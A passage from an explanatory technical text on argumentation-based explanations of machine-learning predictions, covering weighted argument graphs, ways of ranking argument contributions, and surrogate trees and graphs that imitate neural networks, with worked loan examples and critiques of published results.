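*Data-Empowered Argumentation for Dialectically Explainable Predictions* (Cocarascu, Stylianou and colleagues, 2020) generalises AA-CBR into a method called data-empowered argumentation (DEAr) and compares it with decision trees. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of positive cases that the model finds).

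| Data | Task | DEAr | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, 6,000 training examples | Edible or poisonous | 97.6% | 76.2% |
| Mushrooms, 5,000 training examples | Edible or poisonous | 95.4% | 82.6% |
| CelebA photographs | Male or female | 88% | 90% |
| Objects with Attributes photographs | Person or not | 92% | 99% |
| IMDB review sentences | Positive or negative | 73.8% | 72.5% |
| Amazon review sentences | Positive or negative | 79.8% | 77.0% |

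The large advantage on mushrooms is the least convincing of these results. Both methods could use only the 22 features, out of 126, that a neural network had selected. Decision trees usually classify this dataset almost perfectly when they can use all the features. The tree's score also fell with more training examples, which suggests that the comparison was noisy or that something in the setup put trees at a disadvantage.

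On the photographs, DEAr did worse. For Objects with Attributes, its accuracy was 94%, compared with 99% for the tree, so it made about six times as many errors. The review results slightly favour DEAr, but they are the best of several configurations on two sets of only 1,000 sentences each. A classifier made from arguments can therefore sometimes compete with a decision tree, but these results don't establish that it is generally as accurate.

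The researchers also chose the default argument partly based on which one gave the best predictions. For mushrooms, the default was "edible". For CelebA, it was that somebody wearing lipstick is female. A dispute tree that starts from one of these defaults faithfully shows how the classifier works, but a reader could easily mistake the default for a considered judgement about mushrooms or people.

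### Frameworks that decide and frameworks that describe

Čyras and colleagues classify explanations from AA-CBR and DEAr as intrinsic, because the framework itself produces the decision. They call an explanation post-hoc if it comes from a framework built to represent another kind of model. A post-hoc explanation is complete if the framework represents the model exactly, and approximate otherwise.

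A dispute tree describes its framework correctly in all three cases, but the framework produced the decision only in the intrinsic case. One of the survey's examples of the complete case concerns factory schedules. Each argument assigns a job to a machine, and the attacks express the scheduling constraints. An attack between two of a schedule's arguments can show that the schedule is inefficient because two jobs could swap machines. This is true of the schedule, but the program that produced the schedule need not have used any arguments. In the terms used for decision trees, such an explanation can be faithful to the function without being faithful to the computation.

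Čyras and colleagues warn that their categories are "not crisp", and DEAr shows why. Its argumentation framework classifies a mushroom as edible or not, but a neural network first selects which of the mushroom's features the framework receives. The dispute tree is a faithful record only of the steps after that selection.

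## Weighted argumentation and the ranking of its arguments

In the loan officer's file, even a weak argument, once accepted, defeated every argument it attacked. The officer might want a good repayment record to count for more than a doubtful income figure. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) allows this. It is a graph in which arguments can support as well as attack each other, and each argument has a base score from 0 to 1, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are taken into account. A rule called a gradual semantics calculates each argument's final strength from the base scores, attacks and supports.

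### From base scores to final strengths

One common gradual semantics is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, present it as two functions. The first combines the strengths v₁ to vₙ of an argument's attackers into one number, and does the same for its supporters:

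F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

If an argument has no attackers or no supporters, the combined strength of that side is 0. Two attackers of strength 0.5 each combine to 0.75, so the second adds less than the first.

The second function compares the combined attack vₐ with the combined support vₛ and adjusts the base score v₀:

- If vₐ ≥ vₛ, the final strength is v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ).
- If vₛ > vₐ, the final strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ).

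The stronger side therefore moves the argument part of the way from its base score towards 0 or 1.

Suppose the officer gives a base score of 0.5 to the claim that the bank should approve the loan. Argument s, that the applicant repaid all her earlier loans, supports the claim and has a base score of 0.8. Argument a, that her income is too low, attacks the claim and has a base score of 0.6. Argument b, that the income figure is out of date, attacks a and has a base score of 0.5.

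Nothing attacks or supports s or b, so they keep their base scores. The strength of a falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The claim then has support of 0.8 and an attack of 0.3, so its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75. If the bank approves every application above 0.7, she gets the loan.

Anyone who has the graph, the base scores, the formula and the cut-off can repeat these calculations and reach the same verdict. Dejl and colleagues call a QBAF an "inherently faithful" explanation of the predictions it produces, which is true for this calculation. The guarantee doesn't cover how the inputs were produced, such as the officer's reasons for choosing 0.6 or how a language model arrived at its base scores.

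The calculation is also fast when the graph has no cycles. A program calculates each argument's strength after the strengths of all the arguments that point to it, so it visits each argument once.

But the complete explanation can be long, because almost every argument with a route to the claim can change the claim's strength a little, whereas a decision tree's path leaves out most of the tree. An applicant could easily follow four arguments, but with 200 she would probably ask which ones mattered most.

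### Three ways to rank the arguments

Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, compare methods that give each argument a number for its contribution to a claim. Three of them produce these results for the loan:

| Argument | Removal | Shapley value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| s (repaid earlier loans) | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.50 |
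| a (income too low) | −0.15 | −0.225 | −0.25 |
| b (income figure out of date) | +0.15 | +0.075 | +0.30 |
| Total | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.55 |

The removal method deletes an argument and recalculates the claim's strength. Without a, the claim's strength would be 0.90 instead of 0.75, so a contributes −0.15. Without b, a would keep its full strength of 0.6 and the claim's strength would be 0.60, so b contributes +0.15.

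The removal contributions add up to 0.40, but the claim's strength rose by only 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75. The totals differ because b affects the claim only by weakening a. The contribution of b measures how much of a's reduction in the claim's strength b prevented, while the contribution of a measures only the reduction that remained.

Shapley values avoid this by averaging each argument's effect over every order in which the arguments could be added, the same kind of averaging that the Wells Fargo method uses for loan refusals. If a comes before b, it lowers the claim by 0.30, and if it comes after b, by 0.15, so its average is −0.225. Argument b raises the claim by 0.15 when a is already there and does nothing otherwise, so its average is +0.075. The averages for all the arguments must add up to 0.25 because every order starts with the claim at 0.5 and ends with it at 0.75. The disadvantage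 is that the number of combinations to calculate doubles with each added argument, so 30 arguments have more than a billion.

The gradient measures how fast the claim's strength changes as an argument's base score rises slightly. Here the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (s − a(1 − b)), where s, a and b are base scores. The gradient for b is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If the officer raised b's base score from 0.50 to 0.51, the claim's strength would rise from 0.750 to 0.753.

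The methods rank a and b differently. Removal gives them equal importance, Shapley values make a three times as important as b, and gradients make b slightly more important than a. If the bank's letter gave the two most important arguments, it would include her low income under the Shapley method and the out-of-date figure under the gradient method.

These numbers are all exact and correct, but they measure different things. Removing an argument shows what would have happened if nobody had made it, Shapley values divide the claim's total movement among the arguments, and gradients show the effect of a small change to a base score. If a ranking doesn't state which measure it uses, the applicant can't tell what "most important" means.

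Kampik and colleagues also study a version of removal that first deletes all attacks on the argument and all support for it. This measures the effect a would have without interference from b, and puts the contribution of a at −0.30. The other two contributions stay the same, so the total is right here, but Kampik and colleagues show that it can be wrong in other graphs.

### What each method guarantees

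Kampik and colleagues checked the methods against several principles under five gradual semantics: DF-QuAD, Quadratic Energy, the Euler-based semantics, and variants of DF-QuAD and the Euler-based semantics. They considered only graphs without cycles. In the table, "none" means they found a counterexample under all five semantics.

| Principle | Removal | Shapley value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
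| If the claim has moved, some argument has a non-zero contribution | Quadratic Energy and Euler-based only | All five | Quadratic Energy and Euler-based only |
| The contributions add up to the claim's movement | None | All five | None |
| An argument with no route to the claim contributes zero | All five | All five | All five |
| The sign of a contribution matches the effect of removing the argument | All five | None | None |
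| The sign of a non-zero contribution matches the effect of a small change in the base score | None | None | All five |

The modified version of removal fails wherever ordinary removal fails, and it can also give the wrong sign for the effect of removing an argument.

Removal contributions and gradients can both be zero for attackers that together lower a claim's strength. Under DF-QuAD, two attackers of strength 1 lower a claim from 0.5 to 0. Removing either one leaves the claim at 0, so each has a removal contribution of zero. Their gradients are also zero. Shapley values give each attacker −0.25. Applicant B's case in the decision tree was similar, since either of his two flags was enough to send him for review.

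Under Quadratic Energy, a second attacker of strength 1 always has some further effect, so removing it changes the claim's strength. But such effects can become too small to notice. Kampik and colleagues give the example of a claim with a base score of 0.5 and up to 20 supporters of strength 1. With ten supporters, the claim reaches 0.995, and removing one lowers it by only about 0.001, although each supporter's Shapley value is about 0.05. A reader who saw only the removal numbers might think that none of the ten had mattered.

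No method can always match both the effect of removing an argument and the effect of changing it slightly, because the two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose argument e is that the applicant has just started a new job. It supports one argument for the loan (her pay will rise) and two arguments against the loan (she is on probation, and her pay record is short). These three arguments have base scores of 0, so they get all their strength from e. If e has strength x, the claim's strength under DF-QuAD is 0.5 − 0.5x(1 − x).

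With x at 0.6, the claim has a strength of 0.38. Removing e would return it to 0.5, so e has hurt her application. But raising x to 0.7 would also strengthen the claim, to 0.395. She would be better off with no new job in the file, but if it stays, stronger evidence for it would help her. Kampik and colleagues use a graph of this shape to show that the two principles conflict.

They call the principle about small changes "local faithfulness". It is narrower than faithfulness to the computation, since it concerns how the claim's strength responds near the current base scores. Their proof that gradients satisfy it requires the semantics to be differentiable, which DF-QuAD isn't always. If a claim has a base score of 0.2 and equal attack and support, raising the support by 0.01 adds 0.008 to the claim's strength, while lowering it by 0.01 subtracts only 0.002. The direction of the effect is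 still clear, but no single gradient describes both changes.

An argument that affects the result only through another can also contribute more than that other argument, though people might expect it to contribute less. In the loan example, b affects the result only through a but has a larger gradient. Kampik and colleagues found counterexamples to this expectation for every combination of method and semantics except gradients under the Euler-based variant, a case they left open.

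Their case study shows how far the rankings can diverge. It uses a graph of arguments about a film, based on reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, in which the film's final strength is 0.85. Under every method, the writing counted against the film and everything else counted in its favour. Removing the argument about the writing would change the film's strength by only 0.004, the smallest effect of the five arguments, but its gradient of −0.21 is the largest in absolute value.

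### Explaining a change of mind

Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2024), in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, look for the smallest sets of changes that explain why a different option ranks highest in a newer version of a graph.

In their example, an agent is deciding whether to buy or sell a commodity. An argument m about market conditions has a base score of 1. It supports buying, which has a base score of 1, and attacks selling, which has a base score of 5. To keep the arithmetic simple, scores can be any number, and an argument's final score is its base score plus the scores of its supporters minus the scores of its attackers. Buying ends with 2 and selling with 4, so the agent sells.

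Three changes then occur. The base score of m rises to 2. A new argument e, with a base score of 3, attacks selling. Another argument d, with a base score of 1, attacks m and supports e. The table shows the effect of each combination of these changes.

| Changes made | Buying | Selling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
| m | 3 | 3 |
| d | 1 | 5 |
| e | 2 | 1 |
| m and d | 2 | 4 |
| m and e | 3 | 0 |
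| d and e | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 0 |

A set of changes is sufficient if those changes alone would alter the order of the two options. The smallest sufficient sets are {m} and {e}. A counterfactual explanation must be sufficient, and undoing its changes while keeping the others must restore the original order. Only {e} is a minimal counterfactual explanation, because undoing m would still leave buying and selling tied at 1. The necessary explanation is {m, e}, since every sufficient set includes at least one of them.

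They prove that an explanation exists exactly when the update has altered the order. If it has, the full set of changes is always sufficient, and finding a smaller sufficient set is harder.

"Sufficient" is a weaker condition here than for decision trees. Adding features to a tree's sufficient reason never makes it insufficient, but here m is sufficient and m and d together are not. A program therefore can't find every minimal explanation by discarding changes one at a time. The definition also counts a tie as an altered order. Of the two minimal explanations, only the addition of e explains why the agent now prefers to buy, because the change to m only makes the options equal.

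### Explaining why one option beat another

Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, ask why one argument is stronger than another in the same graph. For a given argument in the graph, they subtract its contribution to the second of the compared arguments from its contribution to the first. The contributions can be removal effects, Shapley values or gradients.

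For example, a graph might classify an animal as a zebra or a horse, with every base score at 0.5. Having stripes supports "zebra" and attacks "horse", and being a herbivore supports both. DF-QuAD gives "zebra" 0.875 and "horse" 0.5. Without the stripes, both would have 0.75, so the stripes account for the whole gap of 0.375. Without the argument about diet, the gap would grow to 0.5, so being a herbivore counts against "zebra" in the comparison even though it supports it. It raises the score of "zebra" less than that of "horse" because the stripes already provide much of the support for "zebra".

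Yin and colleagues prove that, if unconnected arguments never affect each other's contributions, subtraction is the only way to combine an argument's contributions to two options into a contrast that meets three conditions. First, swapping the options must reverse the contrast's sign. Second, if the argument contributes nothing to the second option, the contrast must equal its contribution to the first. Third, the contrast between options 1 and 3 must equal the contrast between 1 and 2 plus the contrast between 2 and 3.

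The proof doesn't establish which contributions to subtract, so the earlier disagreement remains. Removal still correctly predicts how deleting an argument would change the gap, and gradients the direction of small changes. Shapley values still add up to the right total, after a correction for any effect the two options have on each other.

Yin and colleagues' medical example shows why someone might want a contrast between two arguments. Its graph connects symptoms to diagnoses and diagnoses to treatments, and antiviral therapy scores higher (0.356) than antibiotics (0.237). Asthma counts against both treatments, so it hardly affects the contrast. A raised white blood cell count barely changes the score for antivirals but strongly favours antibiotics, so it is the symptom that counts most against preferring antivirals. Yin and colleagues made up the graph as an illustration and did not validate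 it clinically.

They also tested whether contrasts could expose a bias they created deliberately. They took 5,278 records from the COMPAS data and raised the risk labels of about 70% of the African-American people in the low and medium categories. They trained a small neural network on the altered data and then translated it into a QBAF.

For one African-American person classified as medium risk, race had the smallest gradient of the eight inputs, at −0.0175. But when the researchers explained why the result was medium instead of low, race had the largest, at 0.2764. The two figures imply that race barely affected the score for "medium" but had a gradient of about −0.29 for "low". The first explanation was correct about the medium score, but the network chose a class by comparing scores, and race affected the result by lowering the score for "low".

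The researchers repeated the comparison on 141 people whose classification fell from medium to low when only their recorded race changed. The average rank of race improved from 5.16 to 2.62, where 1 is the most important, though other inputs still often ranked above it. This is good evidence that contrasts help when race is known to be decisive, but it doesn't show how often they would reveal a bias that nobody had planted.

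### The semantics is a design choice

All of these explanations depend on which gradual semantics someone chooses. One such semantics, Quadratic Energy, adds the strengths of an argument's supporters and subtracts those of its attackers to get a total α, then calculates E = α²/(1 + α²). If α is positive, the argument's strength moves a fraction E of the way from its base score to 1. If α is negative, it moves the same fraction of the way from its base score to 0.

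In the loan example, b gives a total of −0.5 for a, so E is 0.2 and the strength of a falls from 0.6 to 0.48. The claim's total is 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, which makes E about 0.093 and its final strength about 0.546.

| | DF-QuAD | Quadratic Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Strength of the claim | 0.75 | 0.546 |
| Removal contribution of s | +0.40 | +0.140 |
| Removal contribution of a | −0.15 | −0.149 |
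| Removal contribution of b | +0.15 | +0.027 |

With the same graph, base scores and cut-off of 0.7, the bank now refuses the loan. If importance is measured by removing each argument, her low income also narrowly replaces her repayment record as the most important argument.

Two semantics can even differ on whether the arguments raise or lower a claim's strength. Suppose a claim with a base score of 0.5 has two supporters of strength 0.5 and one attacker of strength 0.9. Under Quadratic Energy, the supporters add up to 1, which outweighs the attacker, and the claim's strength rises to about 0.505. Under DF-QuAD, they combine to only 0.75, and the claim's strength falls to 0.425.

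Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, argue that existing semantics give unintuitive results even in simple graphs. Under DF-QuAD, a single attacker of strength 1 reduces an argument with no supporters to 0, whatever its base score. If an argument has both an attacker and a supporter of strength 1, it keeps its base score, even with 50 such attackers and one such supporter. Under the Euler-based semantics, no attack can weaken an argument with a base score of 1.

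One criticism of Quadratic Energy is that it uses only the difference between support and attack. For example, if every argument has a base score of 1, a claim with two attackers and no supporters ends at 0.2. A claim with 1,002 attackers and 1,000 supporters also ends at 0.2, although the two sides are almost equal.

They propose dividing by the amount of argument on both sides. If P is the total strength of the supporters and N that of the attackers, they replace P − N with

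δ = (P − N)|P − N| / (P + N)

or use the larger of P and N as the divisor. When they put δ into the Quadratic Energy formula with P + N as the divisor, the claim has a strength of 0.2 with two attackers and no supporters, 0.5 with three attackers and one supporter, and 0.9 with seven attackers and five supporters.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the arguments represent. If they are votes, seven against five is much closer than two against none, and the new rule reflects that. But if they are independent and equally reliable witnesses, five on each side cancel out and the remaining two are as strong as they would be alone, so the older rule is correct to give both cases the same result. Alfano and colleagues report that Quadratic Energy and both of their own semantics meet all twelve principles they check, so those principles don't settle the matter.

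Their other proposal changes how δ affects the base score τ. It limits 2τ − 1 + γδ to the range from −1 to 1, then rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The number γ sets how much the other arguments count. With γ = 1, the loan claim gets 0.59 or 0.63, depending on the divisor.

The cut-off in this rule partly brings back a problem they had found in DF-QuAD. With γ = 1, an unopposed attacker of strength 1 reduces every argument with a base score of 0.5 or less to exactly 0. If there are two such attackers, removing either one has no effect, so the removal method again gives both a contribution of zero. Quadratic Energy doesn't have this problem, but under it an argument with a positive base score never reaches a strength of 0, however strong the attack.

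### When strengths do not settle

In a graph with cycles, a program can't compute every argument's strength after the strengths of the arguments that point to it. It usually starts with the base scores and repeatedly updates all the strengths together until they stop changing, but sometimes they never do.

Suppose the two valuers' arguments attack each other and both have a base score of 1. Under DF-QuAD, each argument's new strength is 1 minus the other's current strength. Both start at 1, fall to 0 in the first round, return to 1 in the second, and keep alternating forever, so their strengths are formally undefined. If the software stopped after 100 rounds, it would report 1 for both valuations, and after 101 rounds it would report 0. With base scores of 0.9, both strengths converge to about 0.47.

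A semantics that responds less to attacks is more likely to converge. Alfano and colleagues prove that a smoothed version of their second rule always converges if γ is small enough. With the larger of P and N as the divisor, γ must be below 1/d, where d is the largest number of attackers and supporters that any argument has. But the absolute value of δ can't exceed d, so under this condition attacks can't lower an argument's strength by more than about 0.5. An argument with a base score of 1 would stay at about 0.5 or above even if ten arguments of strength 1 attacked it. The condition is stricter than necessary for some graphs, so a larger γ might also converge, but without the guarantee.

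They also claim that the smoothed rule converges for any γ if no argument belongs to more than one cycle. The two valuations are a counterexample, because each belongs to only one cycle, but with base scores of 1 and γ = 3, their strengths keep swinging between about 1 and about 0. In the researchers' tests on 3,000 graphs with up to 3,000 arguments each, their semantics converged at least 95% of the time with γ = 1.

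Another remedy is to let the strengths change gradually instead of jumping to their new values. The two valuations would then fall from 1 to 0.5 and stay there. Yin and colleagues say gradual change has solved the problem in every known case.

This makes the final numbers harder to check. Strengths of 0.7 and 0.3 would also satisfy the DF-QuAD formula for both valuations, as would any other pair that adds up to 1. In a graph without cycles, the formula and base scores determine a single answer. Here, the answer of 0.5 also depends on the starting strengths and how the program changed them, so a faithful explanation has to include both.

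## Trees and argument graphs used to describe another model

Most of the trees and argument graphs discussed so far made the decisions they explained. When a neural network makes the decisions, an analyst can imitate it with a tree or graph, called a surrogate model. A path through a surrogate tree is faithful by construction only to the surrogate.

### Fitting a tree to a network's answers

TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996, is an early program for building such trees. It sends inputs to the trained network, records the outputs as labels, and grows a tree that predicts those labels. Since the network will label any input, TREPAN can also make up inputs. This helps deep in the tree, where few real cases remain. If only six past applicants meet the first four conditions on a path, an ordinary training method has to choose the next test using only those six. TREPAN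 can generate hundreds more applicants who meet the conditions and have the network label them.

*A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) lists later programs that extract trees from networks, including ANN-DT (1999) and Trepan-Plus (2007). People now often call this procedure distillation. *Explainable Evidential Clustering* (Lopes de Souza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2025) describes the same approach for clustering, where a program groups cases without correct answers to learn from. The analyst treats the groups as if they were correct and fits a tree to them.

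### What a fidelity of 95% leaves open

Analysts usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity. If the bank's network and a surrogate tree agree on 950 of 1,000 applications, the fidelity is 95%. For the other 50, the tree's path explains an output that the network did not give. The table shows one way this could happen.

| | Tree approves | Tree refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Network approves | 875 | 25 |
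| Network refuses | 25 | 75 |

The network refused 100 people, the applicants most likely to want an explanation. For 25 of them, the tree's path ends in an approval. The tree therefore mispredicts the network's decision for 25% of refused applicants, compared with 5% of all applicants. If the network had refused only 50 people, a tree with a single leaf marked "approve" would also have had 95% fidelity, without explaining any refusal.

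If the 1,000 applications are a random sample, the true rate of agreement is probably within about 1.5 percentage points of 95%. This estimate limits how often the tree is wrong about similar applicants, but it doesn't identify which ones. It also doesn't apply to kinds of applicants the bank has not seen before, or to the inputs that a program like TREPAN generates.

As with COMPAS and its imitation, agreement on the remaining 950 applicants doesn't show that the two models rely on the same features. Suppose the network refuses people for late payments, and most people with late payments also have high debts. A tree that tests only debt could still produce all 75 shared refusals. An applicant who received her path through the tree as an explanation might pay off her debts and reapply. The tree would then approve her, but the network would refuse her again because of her late payments.

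A path's conditions are sufficient for the tree's prediction, but they are sufficient for the network's only if the network gives that same prediction for every possible input that meets them. Lopes de Souza and colleagues prove that a condition they call representativity is necessary and sufficient for a tree to give abductive explanations of another classifier. They note that people typically assess representativity by measuring how often the tree and the classifier agree on data, which is a much weaker check. Testing a path directly means deciding whether a set of conditions is sufficient for a neural network's output, which is coNP-complete.

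Fidelity also counts every disagreement equally. Lopes de Souza and colleagues study clusterings that can leave a case undecided between groups. If the clustering puts a patient in group 1, a tree that places the patient in "group 1 or group 2" is less wrong than one that places the patient in group 2. They let the user rate how acceptable each kind of mistake is from 0 to 1. Given these preferences, their explanations were satisfactory up to 93% of the time. This isn't comparable to an ordinary fidelity of 93%, because the same tree would score higher with a more tolerant user.

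### Fewer rules, more disagreement

An argument graph can also be a surrogate. In *A Global Model-Agnostic XAI method for the Automatic Formation of an Abstract Argumentation Framework* (2022), Vilone and Longo built an argument graph for each of five neural networks and compared each graph with a tree that the C4.5 algorithm had fitted to the same network.

The program groups the inputs by the network's prediction and divides each group into dense clusters. It turns each cluster into a rule that gives the range of each relevant feature. Two rules conflict if they predict different classes and some inputs meet both. Suppose 50 inputs meet both rules, and the network assigns 30 of them to class S and 20 to class Q. The rule for S then attacks the rule for Q with a weight of 0.6, and the rule for Q attacks the rule for S with a weight of 0.4. The program ignores attacks with weights below 0.55.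 For a new input, it ranks the rules that apply, favouring those with few or weak attackers, and normally predicts the class of the top rule.

| Dataset | Graph: fidelity | Graph: rules | Tree: fidelity | Tree: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 81% | 294 | 99% | 4,064 |
| Avila (copyists of a Bible) | 52% | 139 | 59% | 1,614 |
| Credit card default | 80% | 491 | 99% | 686 |
| Hotel bookings | 52% | 151 | 97% | 6,041 |
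| Online shopping | 100% | 108 | 100% | 52 |

On the hotel bookings data, the tree's predictions matched the network's 97% of the time, but the tree had 6,041 rules, even though each of the network's hidden layers had at most 24 neurons. The graph had only 151 rules, but its predictions differed from the network's almost half the time. Vilone and Longo suggest that the graphs are easier to understand because they are smaller, but even a reader who fully understood this one would often have the wrong explanation for the network's prediction.

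Having fewer rules explains only part of the graph's loss of fidelity. On credit card defaults, the graph had more than two-thirds as many rules as the tree but disagreed with the network about 20 times as often. A box drawn around a cluster also covers inputs outside the cluster, so the rules overlap heavily, and the graph has to resolve conflicts that don't arise in the network.

The tree's results for the Avila dataset look unreliable. Vilone and Longo report that the tree was right on 12% of validation cases and agreed with the network on 59%. But the network was right on 91% of the same cases, so a tree that agreed with it on 59% would have to be right on at least 50%.

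### Arguments made from neurons

Fitting a surrogate to a network's outputs leaves out what happens inside the network. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation, which it passes to the next layer.

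*Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) presents DAX, a method for building argument graphs from a neural network's neurons. The first step is to choose which neurons or groups of neurons to include, and each of these becomes one or more arguments. In the simplest version, a neuron supports a neuron in the next layer if its activation times the connecting weight is positive, and attacks it if the product is negative. For example, a hidden neuron with an activation of 0.8 and a weight of −1.5 towards the output "refuse" contributes −1.2, so it attacks that output. DAX then shows the user a selection of the arguments.

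For a network that sorts news articles by topic, DAX builds a graph that runs from the words, through 20 filters that respond to short sequences of words, to the predicted topic. The graph for one article had 73 arguments, but DAX displays only the three strongest supporters and attackers. It calculates their strengths by passing the prediction's score backwards through the network and dividing it among the neurons. This makes an argument's strength equal the total strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers, but other rules for dividing the score would give different strengths.

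The designer decides how much of the network the argument graph represents. For a small network that predicts reoffending, the graph has 58 inputs, eight hidden neurons and one output, which is nearly the whole network. For VGG16, a large image classifier, the graph links the pixels directly to the last convolutional layer and leaves out all the layers between them. It also leaves out attack relations, partly for simplicity.

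To test faithfulness, Albini and colleagues first disputed the Prediction Assumption, which holds that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations. They made pairs of similar inputs by translating text into another language and back, adding noise to images, or changing one feature in tabular data. Even when the predicted probability changed by less than 5%, the activations inside the networks differed by an average of 19.2% to 41.3%, depending on the network. Explanations of the networks' inner workings should therefore differ too.

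They propose a property called deep-fidelity, which requires similar explanations only if the activations are also similar. When they kept only pairs whose activations differed by less than 20%, the average difference between the strengths of the intermediate arguments fell by 32.2% to 55.8%.

This test is weak evidence of faithfulness because it shows that explanations change along with the network's inner workings, but not that they describe those workings correctly. DAX calculates strengths from the network's internal values, so similar activations should give similar strengths whether or not the explanation is good. The strengths are also absolute values, so a programming error that turned every attack into a support and vice versa would not change the result.

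### A debate about an image

*Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) presents a method that explains a classifier's output through a debate, called a free argumentative exchange (FAX), between two agents, each a trained neural network. One agent argues for the class the classifier predicted, and the other argues for the runner-up. They take turns putting forward a feature of the image, such as a pattern in one region. Each agent chooses from a codebook, a collection of features typical of its class. An agent treats its opponent's feature as a support if the feature raises the agent's own confidence in the predicted class, and otherwise as an attack. The two agents can therefore disagree about which side a feature favours.

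The method also relies on a surrogate, a second classifier trained to imitate the original using only features from the codebooks. Kori and colleagues use the surrogate to measure faithfulness in two ways. "Correctness" is how often it gives the true label. "Completeness" is how often it matches the original classifier when given only the features from the debate. The table shows both measures for DenseNet-121, one of the two kinds of classifier they tested, along with the classifier's own accuracy.

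| Images | Training of the classifier | Classifier's accuracy | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | Correct labels | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Human faces | 10% of labels switched | 61% | 91% | 100% |
| Human faces | None (random weights) | 48% | 53% | 97% |
| Animal faces | Correct labels | 96% | 78% | 99% |
| Animal faces | 10% of labels switched | 47% | 71% | 91% |
| Animal faces | None (random weights) | 32% | 55% | 72% |

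When the labels were correct, the best of four standard methods for scoring image regions or features reached only 74% completeness on human faces and 70% on animal faces.

Correctness measures the surrogate's accuracy, not its faithfulness to the classifier. On human faces with switched labels, the surrogate was right 91% of the time and the classifier only 61%. If both figures use the same test labels, the two models must have disagreed on at least 30% of the images. The same reasoning gives a disagreement of at least 18% on animal faces with correct labels.

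Completeness compares the surrogate with the classifier, and it is nearly perfect in several rows. Oddly, though, the surrogate matches the classifier much better when it sees only the features from the debate. One possible reason is that the classifier's output determines which two agents take part, and each agent uses the codebook for its class. The features could then reveal the predicted class even if they had little to do with the image. Jacovi and Goldberg found a similar problem with selected words, whose positions alone could partly reveal a model's answer. A test for this problem here would have the agents choose features from their codebooks at random and check whether the surrogate could still match the classifier.

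The debate also doesn't determine the verdict, whereas in an argumentation framework it would. The DenseNet classifiers trained with correct labels gave a definite answer for every image, but the two agents agreed by the end of only 24% of the debates about animal faces and 42% of those about human faces.

### Translating a network exactly

Some translations lose nothing, because the original model already has the structure of an argument graph. *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks* (Potyka, 2020) shows that a multilayer perceptron, a standard network in which values pass forward from layer to layer, is already a kind of QBAF. Each neuron is an argument, each connection with a positive weight is a support, and each connection with a negative weight is an attack. The connections keep their weights, so one attack can count for more than another.

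Potyka concentrates on networks that use the logistic activation function, φ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A neuron with bias b becomes an argument with base score β = φ(b), the activation it would have if nothing reached it. Its final strength is

φ(ln(β/(1 − β)) + Σ w·s)

where s is the strength of each attacker or supporter and w is the weight of its connection. Since ln(β/(1 − β)) is just b, this is the network's own formula.

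Suppose a neuron has a bias of −1 and receives a value of 1 with weight 2 and a value of 0.5 with weight −1. Its total is −1 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, so its activation is φ(0.5) = 0.62. As an argument, it has a base score of φ(−1) = 0.27, one supporter and one attacker, and a final strength of 0.62.

Every argument's strength therefore equals the activation of its neuron, so the graph is faithful to the network's internal computation as well as to its input-output function. But the graph is no smaller than the network. With ten inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output, it has 211 arguments and 11,100 attacks and supports. Most of the arguments also have no text. A loan officer might argue that an income figure is out of date, but the argument representing hidden neuron 37 has only a numerical strength. Potyka says that such networks remain difficult to understand because of their size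 and density, and sees more promise in combining them with small argument graphs written by people.

In 2022, Caglar Aytekin showed how to rewrite a neural network as a decision tree with exactly the same outputs. The construction is easiest to follow for networks whose neurons use the ReLU activation function, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Each neuron is then either on or off, and once those states are known, the rest of the network is a weighted sum.

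Suppose a bank's network has two hidden neurons. One computes max(0, d − 3), where d is the applicant's debt in thousands of pounds, and the other computes max(0, 2 − y), where y is her years in her job. The network adds the first value to twice the second and refuses anyone who scores above 3. The equivalent tree tests whether the debt is above 3 and then whether she has been in her job for less than 2 years. If both are true, her score is (d − 3) + 2(2 − y) = d − 2y + 1, so the last test on that branch is whether d − 2y is above 2. An applicant who owes £5,000 and has been in her job for one year scores 4, so both the network and the tree refuse her.

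Every hidden neuron adds a test to each path, so n neurons can produce 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. For the network with two hidden layers of 100, that is about 10⁶⁰. Many of these are impossible because ten inputs can't switch 200 neurons on and off independently, but up to about 4 × 10²⁶ could remain. Each path could have 200 tests, and each test would usually involve a weighted sum of all ten inputs instead of a single feature. With a curved activation function such as the logistic, neurons aren't just on or off, so an exact tree of this kind would need infinitely many branches.

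A path through such a tree correctly records which neurons were on. The path is exactly faithful to the network's function but only partly faithful to its computation, because the network computes a whole layer at once while the tree runs one test after another.

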